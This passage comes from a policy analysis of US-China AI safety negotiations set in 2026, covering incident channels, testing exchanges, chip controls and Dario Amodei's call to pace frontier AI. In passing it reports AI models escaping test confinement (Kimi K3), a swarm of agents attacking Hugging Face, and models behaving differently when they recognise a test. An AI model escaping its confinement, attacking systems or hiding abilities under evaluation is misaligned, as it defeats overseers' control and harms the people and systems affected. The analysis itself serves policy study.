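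If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right, the presidents have already made a broader promise than Sun suggested, covering military decisions in general, but without first setting the definitions he wanted. Agreeing to such a broad promise is easier than applying it.

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su and Jia (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn against relying on the nuclear comparison and describe two mistakes. One is to treat AI like nuclear technology because both are disruptive, although they differ technically and in how they affect the world. The other is to see China and the United States as a new version of the Cold War rivals and forget everyone else. Sun's proposal mostly withstands this criticism because it is about nuclear weapons themselves. The criticism would apply more strongly if someone extended his approach to frontier models in general, since a government can count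 and guard its warheads but can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

Some Americans share the doubt. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the former negotiator James Andrew Lewis said at a Brookings event on 6 October that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. His reasons were that the countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the necessary data.

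### Seven proposals

The table applies Cai's principles and her later criteria to seven proposals that American and Chinese participants have raised or might raise. A verdict is "stated" if a proponent has given it in substance and "inferred" if it only follows from what proponents have written.

| Proposal | Verdict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Accept | Stated |
| An exchange of testing methods | Accept | Stated |
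| White-box inspection by the other country | Refuse | Stated |
| Chip controls as a safety measure | Refuse | Inferred |
| Easier chip controls in return for safety steps | Unclear | Inferred |
| Distillation as a safety issue | Refuse, unless it concerns a specific dangerous capability | Inferred |
| Limits on open-weight models | Refuse a general limit | Stated |
| | Consider a narrow one | Inferred |

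### The incident channel

After talks with He Lifeng in New York in September, Bessent said that the American side had proposed a channel for sharing information about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), a Hungarian report. Cai and Xiao had both recommended incident communication in May, so an American proposal can be something that Chinese scholars already wanted.

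The governments have not announced the details that would determine whether the channel is safe for China. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether an "incident" might be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The stolen model matters most here, because if theft counts as an incident, American officials could use the safety channel in a trade dispute, by pursuing Chinese companies over distillation.

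Qi has proposed the most careful design. In the CISS report he says that the channel shouldn't try to resolve a crisis. It should establish whether a dangerous anomaly involving AI is real, whether it is local or still spreading, whether a system is working at reduced capacity, and whether someone has disguised what is happening. It shouldn't assign blame while events are under way. Each side would send a short form with a minimum of information:

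- when the incident happened
- which sector it affected
- how confident the sender is about who or what caused it
- whether there are signs of disguise
- what the sender has done to stop it spreading

The third item fits poorly with Qi's wish to keep blame out of the channel, because even a tentative statement about the cause implicates someone. He probably couldn't leave it out, since the other government will ask about the cause first. The form is otherwise modest and reveals little about how the model works.

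Dong Ting argues for such a channel by pointing to the Cold War hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one important letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy. The two countries agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and first used it officially during the 1967 Middle East war. It gave leaders a few hours in which they didn't have to react, though Dong doesn't claim that it settled any of their basic conflicts. She wants leaders to have a similar pause when fake videos or other AI-generated content could set off a crisis before anyone has checked it.

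For a channel to work, the two governments also need information to send through it. The consultant Paul Triolo, interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. He added that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests a more modest start, which he calls "selective sharing". According to China Daily, he would have the two sides begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and build from there. Sharing so little would make the channel weak at first, but neither government could do much harm with it.

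### Testing methods and white-box inspection

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced before the Shenzhen meeting is the kind Cai accepts, provided neither side treats its own results as binding on the other. In her August interview, she listed questions that common methods could address, including whether a model contains malicious code or makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, and whether agents depart from the goals people set them. She would share evaluation standards for dangerous biology but not the sensitive data.

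At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie similarly argued that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either country to restraints. His examples were how to evaluate loss of control, how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a test environment that confines a model. Given the summer's escapes, each would help laboratories in both countries.

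An exchange of methods still favours the side with better methods. American and British institutes have published more tools, and the Shanghai laboratory already uses some British software, so the common method might be a Western one with a Chinese endorsement. Chinese experts can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by contributing their own tests.

White-box inspection would make each side much more certain, because an inspector might find abilities that the model hides in conversation. Cai rejects it, and both countries have secrets to protect.

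Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so an American government laboratory can already download them and study their internals without permission. No Chinese inspector can do the same with a closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI. A mutual inspection would be reciprocal in form, and it might seem to favour China because the weights of the leading American models are probably worth more to a competitor. Proponents could point out in negotiations that China's openness has already given the Americans part of a white-box inspection, though not the training data, and that China has received little in return, but none of them appears to have done so.

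### Chips and safety concessions

Cai's three tests are meant for proposals that China can refuse. Chip controls fail all three, because they restrict China but not the United States, their scope has grown repeatedly, and Washington and a few allies decide on them. But that result isn't very informative, since Washington doesn't offer the controls as cooperation and doesn't need China's consent.

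Proponents mainly want to keep chips out of the AI talks. Cai doubts that cooperation could extend to chips, and Sun advised discussing them elsewhere. In September the governments seem to have kept chips out of their AI dialogue, even though they held it within trade consultations. Infostart, citing Reuters, reports that they did not discuss American export restrictions on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

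It is unclear how the principles apply to trading chips for safety. Such a deal looks reciprocal because each side gives something up. To someone who holds version B, easier access to chips would also be better evidence of American good faith than any speech, because Washington would be giving up something it values.

Cai's second principle counts against a deal, because a deal would tie safety to trade, which she wants to avoid. It would also weaken the argument that China has its own reasons to act, since making its models safer in exchange for eased controls implies that safety is a favour to the Americans. Washington could then threaten to restore the controls whenever it was dissatisfied, so a promise about biological weapons would depend on the chip trade.

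Beijing may not value the American side of the bargain very highly either. NCAFP (2026), a May paper from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, describes Beijing as ambivalent about buying Nvidia's H200 chips, partly because it fears they would create new security vulnerabilities. According to the paper, a bargain with major concessions would probably demand too much of both governments, and Beijing expects Washington to return to competition eventually. Kyle Chan likewise called a grand bargain "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. The chips-for-safety question may therefore matter more as a test of sincerity than as a possible deal.

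### Distillation

American officials reportedly wanted to raise distillation in the September dialogue. Cai hasn't said whether China should discuss it there. In her August interview, she lists it among the American government's worries and says Anthropic wants to stop competitors from using it to gain frontier capabilities.

Under her principles, a complaint that a Chinese company copied an American model to save money concerns property and contracts, so it belongs in trade talks or in court. But if someone copied a model's ability to design pathogens without its safeguards, the danger would cross borders. That complaint could belong in a safety dialogue if the Americans named the capability and accepted the same complaint about their own companies.

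The accusation would still be hard to prove, because the company making it holds most of the evidence in its records of who used its model and for what. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to test the claim would have to ask for those records, and the company could refuse, citing privacy or security. An independent examiner might help, but the two governments would have to agree on one.

### Open-weight models

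Cai says governments shouldn't turn open-source models into a security problem, so she would presumably reject any general limit on publishing weights. She has also described how Washington could exclude Chinese models without announcing a ban. It could put their developers on the Entity List, stop American companies from hosting the models, change its procurement rules or issue security advisories. An advisory is the hardest of these to judge from Beijing, because it might report a real flaw.

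In the same interview, she suggests "tiered openness" rather than unlimited openness, with different degrees of access for different technologies. She also suggests better licences, patents and records of where a technology came from. She wants to spread Chinese open-source models abroad while protecting China's core achievements. Her reason is commercial, but the same tiers could serve safety. A company that already holds some work back to protect its business could also hold back a model that failed a test for dangerous biological capabilities.

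A narrow limit like this fits Cai's criteria because the danger crosses borders and no developer would have to show its weights to a foreign government. It would also bind American companies such as Meta, which Cai describes as favouring open weights. We can only infer whether she would accept it.

### Equal rules with unequal effects

A rule with the same terms for both countries can still restrict one much more than the other. Suppose the two governments agree to review every powerful model for three months before its developer publishes the weights. If Chinese companies publish the weights of four of their five best models and American companies publish the weights of one of their five best, the review delays four Chinese releases and one American release. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic to assume that Chinese companies publish the weights of a larger share of their best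 models.

Other rules would mainly restrict the United States. In the CISS report, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that the American path to general AI concentrates resources on ever stronger models, while the Chinese path spreads AI through industry and public services. If he is right, a limit on training the largest models would slow the United States first, and strict rules on AI in factories and city government would burden China more. An agreement that included both kinds of rules might balance their unequal effects.

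Unequal effects can't prove that a proposal is a form of pressure, because almost any useful rule will restrain one country more than another. A better test is whether another rule would deal with the same danger while spreading the burden more evenly. A ban on publishing powerful models would fail that test if a ban on publishing only those with dangerous biological skills gave nearly the same protection. This test goes beyond anything Cai has written, though it is in the spirit of her boundaries.

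The imbalance also changes over time. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from about 9 per cent in May. Benchmark scores are a crude measure of danger. But if the gap keeps closing, Chinese negotiators will have less reason to judge every rule as the country that is behind, and some reason to want rules they could accept whether China is behind or ahead.

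### Promises that nobody can check

Cai's refusal of intrusive audits protects Chinese secrets but leaves black-box testing as the main way to check whether a promise is being kept. A black-box test can show whether a public model helps with a cyberattack, but not what a company runs internally, whether a forbidden training run has continued, or whether the model behaved well only because it detected the test.

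This weakness also hurts proponents at home. The best answer to version B would be evidence that American companies obey the same rules as Chinese ones. If neither country admits inspectors, Beijing can't get that evidence, and an official defending a deal has to ask critics to trust American reports. Yuyuan Tantian's demand for third-party audits of American companies would help, but Washington would probably ask for the same in China.

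Each government could instead inspect its own companies closely and share a summary, which the other government would compare with results from its own black-box tests. That would catch some false reports and miss others. It is safer to start with agreements that work even without inspection, such as a channel for reporting incidents. This needs less verification than a limit on training, because a government gains little by lying about an accident that it wants the other side to recognise as an accident.

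### China's own record

American negotiators can apply the same tests to China. Half of the leading developers in Concordia AI's count published no safety results, Kimi K3's escape happened in a British test, and the Chinese government's safety framework names no models in its examples of deception. Chinese laboratories may have had fewer incidents or may have disclosed fewer, and an outsider can't tell which.

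The two governments' accounts of their talks differ in a similar way. After the September round, Bessent described the American proposal for a notification mechanism, while Chinese state media gave few details about AI, according to Infostart. Bessent has his own reasons for speaking publicly, but readers still depend mostly on him to learn what the two sides discussed.

Xi's objection to overstretching national security also applies to China's own policies. Beijing's hesitation over the H200 seems to come partly from fear that the American chip is a security risk. Qi writes that Chinese data rules emphasise national sovereignty. China also requires security assessments of many public AI services. These precautions may all be reasonable, but an American official would say the same of US restrictions, and Cai's principles don't provide a way to decide between the two claims.

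Cai could answer that a country may set conditions for its own market as long as it doesn't present them as international standards. That distinction is fair and matches what she wrote about unilateral test results. But it would also allow the United States to keep Chinese models out of its market for security reasons, which she criticises. And if Chinese negotiators take up Liu Chong's demand that American companies disclose first, the Americans will ask which Chinese companies will disclose next, and when.

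## The hardest case: American companies that want both a slowdown and chip controls

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi and Trump were due to meet in Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for both slower frontier AI development on safety grounds and measures to hold China back. It is the best evidence so far for the containment charge. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay.

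Proponents of talks usually have to answer suspicions about motives that Americans don't admit. But Amodei admitted that he wants chip controls to keep the United States ahead of China.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He was also alarmed by the swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

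Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so they could check training methods as well as finished models and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and that the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

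He therefore asks more specific things of American companies than of China. He asks China to cooperate in global pacing and accept some way of verifying its compliance.

Amodei's views on chips are less friendly. He warned that everyone, including Americans, would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that Amodei asked for stronger chip controls and a crackdown on alleged distillation. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a republished Global Times report, quotes him as writing that his measures, if Washington carried them out well, would "slow China's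 progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

Global Times shortened another of Amodei's sentences in a way that changed its meaning. He had called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which ranks it first among autocracies. The newspaper left out the first words and reported that he had described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which removed the criticism and made him seem to rank China first overall.

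### Why he wants both

Amodei first makes a political argument, that if democratic countries don't build advanced AI, they leave it to authoritarian powers. In its May policy paper on 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies have to lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms. It called computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and credited export controls with defending democracies' advantage in it.

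His second ground connects the controls to safety. As Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, points out, Amodei accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down. An invented calculation shows why this would make him want chip controls. Let L be the American lead in months, s the months that American laboratories give up for extra safety work, and c the months by which chip controls delay Chinese laboratories. The lead that remains is

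L + c − s

If American companies lead China by seven months and slow down for six, they keep a one-month lead without chip controls. If controls delay China by 12 months, they keep a 13-month lead. Someone who believes both that AI is dangerous and that China must not lead can therefore support the controls because they make it easier for American companies to slow down without losing their lead.

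The same calculation looks worse from Beijing. Chinese companies lose 12 months without having agreed to anything, and nothing ensures that they spend the delay on safety. If China also agreed to slow down by 6 months, the two delays would cancel out and the lead would stay at 7 months without the controls.

Amodei has both safety and political reasons for supporting chip controls. If he wanted them only to buy time for safety work, he could offer to relax them once China had verifiably slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restates the plan as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His political reasons therefore seem to matter to him at least as much as his safety reasons. But by "holding the line" he may only mean that Washington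 should keep the controls while it negotiates, and the phrase doesn't show what he would accept after a verified agreement.

### The Chinese response

In an editorial against the essay on 13 September, Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. An opinion article in China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to an episode of the Trivium China Podcast recorded a few days after Xi's visit to Washington.

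The essay's timing made a calm reception less likely. Days earlier, the FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

Few of these critics denied that AI is dangerous. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, came closest when he told Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more dangerous than it is. Guo's word "fearmongering" is ambiguous because the reporter had asked about an essay that warned about both AI and China. The Global Times editors argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", an argument that makes sense only if those risks are real.

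China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also published an essay on AI risk that month, calling for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a top Chinese security official, apparently Chen, accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. Chen combined the two beliefs that make up version B, and as the minister in charge of counter-intelligence, he had no obvious reason to repeat an American scare story.

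China Daily focused on the American companies' motives. Its article, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, accused them of trying to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The last two alleged aims have nothing to do with China. If investors were the main audience, the warning would be selfish, but its purpose would not be to contain China.

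The objections to Amodei's terms are harder to answer. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The comparison fits Amodei's second step, in which democratic countries would first agree on standards among themselves, but it is unfair to his third, which includes China.

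Some outside observers also think China objects mainly to the terms. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards.

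Chan identifies an objection to slowing down that has little to do with distrust of Americans. Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close the gap with their American competitors, while policymakers concentrate on secure supply chains and wider use of AI. Both have little reason to slow down if they think a crisis is years away.

### What the essay shows about motive

The essay comes close to proving part of version B, because Amodei says in it that he wants chip controls to slow China. But he could have said so without exaggerating any risk. An executive who fears AI and distrusts the Chinese government would publish much the same essay as one who fears only Chinese competition, so asking for both a slowdown and chip controls doesn't show which he is.

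Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators is stronger evidence that he cares about more than competitors, since an executive who didn't would be reluctant to let outsiders watch his company train its models. Two weeks earlier, Yuyuan Tantian had asked Washington to subject American companies to third-party audits as proof that the rules bound them too. Amodei offered something similar for his own company, and by November Anthropic had started working with such evaluators. But the offer would satisfy few critics in Beijing, because METR, the evaluator he named as an example, is American, and a company's voluntary offer is weaker than the government investigation that the Chinese writers wanted.

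Americans have also criticised combining a slowdown with chip controls. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, writes that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. If loss of control is the main danger, an American lead protects nobody unless the Americans use it to make their systems safer. Amodei says they would, but the plan depends on competing companies keeping to it.

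Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post attacked Anthropic, reasons much as Amodei does. ChinaTalk quotes him saying that if he delayed DeepSeek's training, other companies would build equally capable models anyway. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Each man fears where AI is going but keeps building it, partly because he thinks a particular rival would use it worse. Anyone who accepts that Liu could be sincere about this has the same reason to accept that Amodei could be.

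### Pauses and other sacrifices

American laboratories paused some of their training in 2026. A pause delays products and gives competitors time, so a company that had invented the danger would have little reason to pause. The pauses are good evidence against version A but much weaker evidence against version B, since a company can fear its own models and still want to hold China back. The pauses also covered only some training, and a laboratory whose agents have just embarrassed it may stop work to reassure customers and regulators.

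In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The clearest example of such a sacrifice in Fudan University's June critique of the company is its dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then told federal agencies to suspend use of Anthropic's products, and the company said in court that it stood to lose billions of dollars in 2026.

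The Fudan researchers take a less charitable view of that dispute, pointing out that the ban on surveillance protects Americans but doesn't cover foreign intelligence work. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the company's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official who reads this has reason to distrust Anthropic whether or not it sincerely fears loss of control. The official might also notice that the company released two powerful models on 9 June, five days after it called for the option of a pause.

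### Trump's refusal

Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would help China. On 13 September he said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the next day he called efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had made the same argument on 8 September, before the essay appeared. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause".

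Trump thought a slowdown would let China overtake the United States, while the Chinese state press thought it would preserve the American lead. They could both be right if Trump meant a slowdown by American laboratories alone and the state press meant one in which Chinese laboratories slowed down while the chip controls stayed in place.

Proponents can cite Trump's refusal as further evidence against a coordinated American plan, because a government that wanted to use a slowdown to contain China probably wouldn't denounce it as a gift to China. But the refusal also supports critics who say that Washington only wants to win, and the chip controls remain in place. Trump's opposition is not evidence about Amodei's motives, because the two men disagree about how to stay ahead.

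Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that, oddly, an American president sided with Beijing against restraint. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Neither government agreed to any slowdown.

### What proponents have said about slowing down

Few proponents of talks are known to have answered Amodei's essay directly, though some may have done so in Chinese or in private. Concordia AI covered the pacing debate in its 23 September brief, below a headline about China's own new safety framework. The most detailed analysis from an institution that favours talks is the Fudan critique from June, which addresses Anthropic's earlier proposal. Cai Cuihong is deputy director of the centre that published it but is not one of its five authors.

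The critique is hard on Anthropic but not hostile to cooperation. Three weeks earlier, Fudan University (2026) had called the long-term prospects for US-China cooperation on AI "promising". The Fudan researchers take their doubts about the risk from the American scientists Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who think Anthropic has overstated how near self-improving AI is. Much of the researchers' case about commercial motives also comes from Americans, including Altman, who had accused the company of "fear-based marketing". Chinese criticism of Anthropic therefore relies on American sources about as much as some Chinese warnings about AI do.

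Their practical objections are more useful, because each suggests something that a slowdown would need:

- Laboratories can train models secretly in private data centres, so a deal would need a way to verify that everyone had slowed down.
- No independent body exists to do the checking, so governments would have to create one.
- Thousands of start-ups and open-source developers fall outside any deal between leading companies.
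- Models change within months or weeks, while negotiators need much longer to agree on a treaty.
- Anthropic had offered only a vague willingness to join a pause, so a fair deal would have to commit the company that proposed it.

The Fudan researchers don't present these as conditions for Chinese support, and the problem of decentralised developers may have no solution. But Anthropic shares some of their concerns. In June it had said that a meaningful pause would have to include laboratories in different countries, that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, and that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons.

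The critics make a weaker argument when they call it suspicious that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause but wanted a slowdown once his company was preparing to sell shares. Amodei says the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so nobody would have known how to use the time. That explanation is plausible, though it also suits a company that kept building models. The letter helps proponents more than critics, because two leading Chinese scientists, Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun, signed it more than three years before Amodei called for a slowdown. Huang has since argued for building defences faster instead.

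Xue Lan comes closest to agreeing with part of Amodei's proposal. Two months before the essay, he said that AI must not reach the stage of improving itself without human engineers. In November, Amodei proposed that American law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Both men describe the same danger, but Xue didn't say that China should accept a speed limit or how anyone would enforce one.

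Proponents seldom say outright that scientists' warnings differ from companies' policy demands, but some treat them separately. A Tsinghua CISS article from before the September dispute quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, on the need for urgent action as AI approaches human abilities. It also cites remarks by Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai as signs of a similar consensus in China. The article uses Hassabis's warning as evidence of the danger without adopting his company's view of what China should do.

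This separation is the best answer proponents have to Amodei. A reader can accept his account of the Hugging Face attack, which other people also investigated, and reject his advice on chips. But this answer defends talks better than it defends a slowdown. China would lose little from an incident channel if the Americans were insincere, so the channel is worth trying even if good faith is unlikely. China could lose far more by slowing down while the controls stay in place. If the possible loss C were 15 and the possible gain B were 10, the threshold C / (B + C) would rise to a 60 per cent chance of good faith, and that much confidence is hard to justify given Amodei's stated wish to widen the American lead.

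Refusing to cooperate wouldn't remove the chip controls. If Beijing cares most about access to chips, it may still prefer to withhold cooperation as a bargaining tool. But if it is more afraid of losing control of AI, it could accept a mutual slowdown even under the controls, provided the Americans gave up at least as much. No Chinese advocate of talks seems to have made this argument publicly, and it would be risky to make in China, where it could sound like accepting the controls.

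Some Americans want the two governments to discuss the pace of AI development anyway, and the Center for American Progress argues that Washington has an obligation to try. A Chinese negotiator could ask whether the chip controls would ease as China verifiably slowed down. An American who wanted the controls only to buy time for safety should be willing to agree to that.

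## Whether the replies have persuaded anyone in China

It is hard to find anyone in China who changed their mind because of what proponents of talks have argued, though the arguments themselves are easy to find. Officials seldom say what convinced them, and scholars who stop making the containment charge don't announce it. The evidence also differs among officials, who decide whether China talks to the United States; researchers and policy scholars, who advise the officials or build the models; and the public, which hears about AI risk mainly through the press.

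### Replies written for foreigners

Several of the best-known replies first appeared in English. Xiao Qian published hers in the American magazine Foreign Policy on 31 August 2026, and Cai Cuihong set out her principles in China Daily, an English-language state newspaper. People who make the containment charge mostly read and write in Chinese, so these articles may never have reached them. A Chinese official could also welcome such an article without accepting its argument, because it makes China look reasonable abroad.

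CISS put a Chinese translation of Xiao's article on its website three days later, marked "for reference only". The argument is the same in both languages. The translation keeps her complaint that Beijing has no clear public agenda for the dialogue but softens it slightly, saying that the United States shapes the discussion only "to a certain extent" (在一定程度上). In English she calls it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without official talks, while the Chinese text says only that the gap attracted the world's attention. The English headline is about achieving AI safety "despite mutual distrust", but the Chinese headline leaves out the distrust and refers to practical cooperation alongside competition. The Chinese text also adds a sentence noting that the foreign ministry has used similar wording about risk.

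These changes make the article safer for a Chinese institution to publish, but they don't answer the charge. Both versions concede that Washington keeps expanding sanctions and export controls, but neither discusses the suspicion that the warnings are also meant to contain China. Xiao may have had good reason to leave this out, because a Chinese scholar who vouched for American sincerity would risk political or reputational trouble for themselves or their employer. In both languages, she asks for meetings where experts from the two countries can disagree openly without that risk.

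Proponents do warn Chinese readers about AI. In March 2026 CISS published a Chinese-language report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, with chapters by Xiao, Sun Chenghao, Qi Haotian and Lu Chuanying. It grew out of meetings in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group. The title of the last chapter contains 遏制 (containment), but the word refers to how China and the United States might contain terrorists' and criminals' use of AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) described a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in London in April. The signatories warned that non-state actors with limited skills could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year.

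When advocates of talks discuss containment in Chinese, they tend to agree that it is happening. Qi wrote in his 2025 paper that Washington was trying to contain Chinese AI, and Cai told Guancha.cn that the "small yard" of restricted technologies kept growing. Chinese readers therefore get a warning about AI and a complaint about American policy, often from the same scholar, but seldom an explanation of how an honest warning could come from a country with that policy.

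### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote his essay on AI risk for domestic readers, so it is better evidence of what officials think. It appeared on 13 September 2026 in China Cyberspace, a magazine managed by the internet regulator.

In Cowhig's 2026 translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen opens with Xi Jinping's instructions and describes AI as a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers. Innovation is to be the main driving force and security the baseline requirement. He then turns to the risks, putting political security first. According to *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, he fears that "hostile forces" will use deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to spread political rumours and divide society. He also warns that AI helps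 foreign intelligence agencies collect secrets, and that it is getting better at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them.

Chen plainly thinks AI is dangerous, but the danger he describes comes mostly from foreign adversaries, while Xiao emphasises criminals and accidents. The difference matters because the argument from shared harm works only when both governments fear the same thing. If Chen suspects that these adversaries are American, he has no reason to ask Washington for help against them. His concern about software flaws leaves more room for cooperation, since criminals can exploit the same flaws in both countries.

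Chen also writes that countries with an advantage in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards. This is close to version B of the containment charge. He doesn't mention the American calls for a slowdown or propose one himself. His essay is therefore evidence that a senior official rejects version A, but not that the replies to version B have persuaded him. He also has an institutional interest in the subject, because a larger system for controlling AI risk would probably give his ministry more to do.

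China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gave foreign readers a milder version of Chen's essay. It opened with the proposed system for preventing risks and the need to keep AI development healthy and orderly. Both points are in the essay, but the report's opening does not mention that Chen put political security at the top of his list.

Chen doesn't speak for every part of the government. In a November column for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Samm Sacks (2026), of the think tank New America, compared Chen's essay with a September report linked to the internet regulator. That report covers dangers ranging from attacks on power and transport systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and it recommends evaluating AI systems before release. Sacks thought it could pass for an American or European safety memo. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes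 Rogue, Expect Opacity* that party cadres have also been reading up on international theories of AI's "catastrophic risks".

The shared vocabulary can make agreement look greater than it is. Writing for the China Media Project in 2025, Alex Colville examined Chinese standards for AI *anquan* that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The standards list 31 main risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Ten of the 17 companies that signed China's domestic safety commitments helped draft those standards. A Chinese official who agrees that models need more safety testing may therefore mean testing their answers on topics such as Taiwan.

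### People's Daily Online, June 2026

On 25 June, People's Daily Online (2026), the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article that accuses Americans of smearing Chinese AI and urges the two countries to cooperate on AI. It appeared in the site's English edition, so it too was partly meant for foreigners.

The accusation starts with a report by the American journalist Taylor Lorenz that Build American AI had paid for an influencer campaign praising American AI and portraying Chinese AI as a threat. Lu Chuanying called such campaigns a tool for "decoupling", or separating the two economies. He said their political aim was tougher sanctions and their economic aim was to protect American companies' market share. Li Yan of CICIR added that efforts to block technological exchange are hard to defend openly, so some Americans call China's AI industry a security threat to justify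 "containment policies". In the same article, Li also said that all countries face risks from the misuse of large models and that China and the United States should deepen their exchanges.

Lu and Li are consistent, because the campaign they object to concerned Chinese AI, not AI in general. Someone can reject the claim that Chinese chatbots endanger American families and still accept that a powerful model could help an attacker. But the article doesn't explain this distinction, and it lists Anthropic's complaint about distillation among the smears. A reader could easily conclude that all American warnings about AI are aimed at China.

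In the article, experts close to the party both make the accusation and recommend talks, so the proponents can succeed without refuting it. The experts disagreed about how much trust is needed first. Li wanted cooperation "on the basis of mutual trust", a hard condition to meet in 2026, while Chen Qi of Tsinghua University suggested building trust by starting in non-sensitive areas. Unlike Li, Xiao would begin while distrust remains high.

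### How much power the safety experts have

Persuading safety experts would matter little if nobody in government listened to them. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group concerned with technological competition, judged in its essay *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (29 September 2026) that the people in China who worry about frontier risk have little institutional power.

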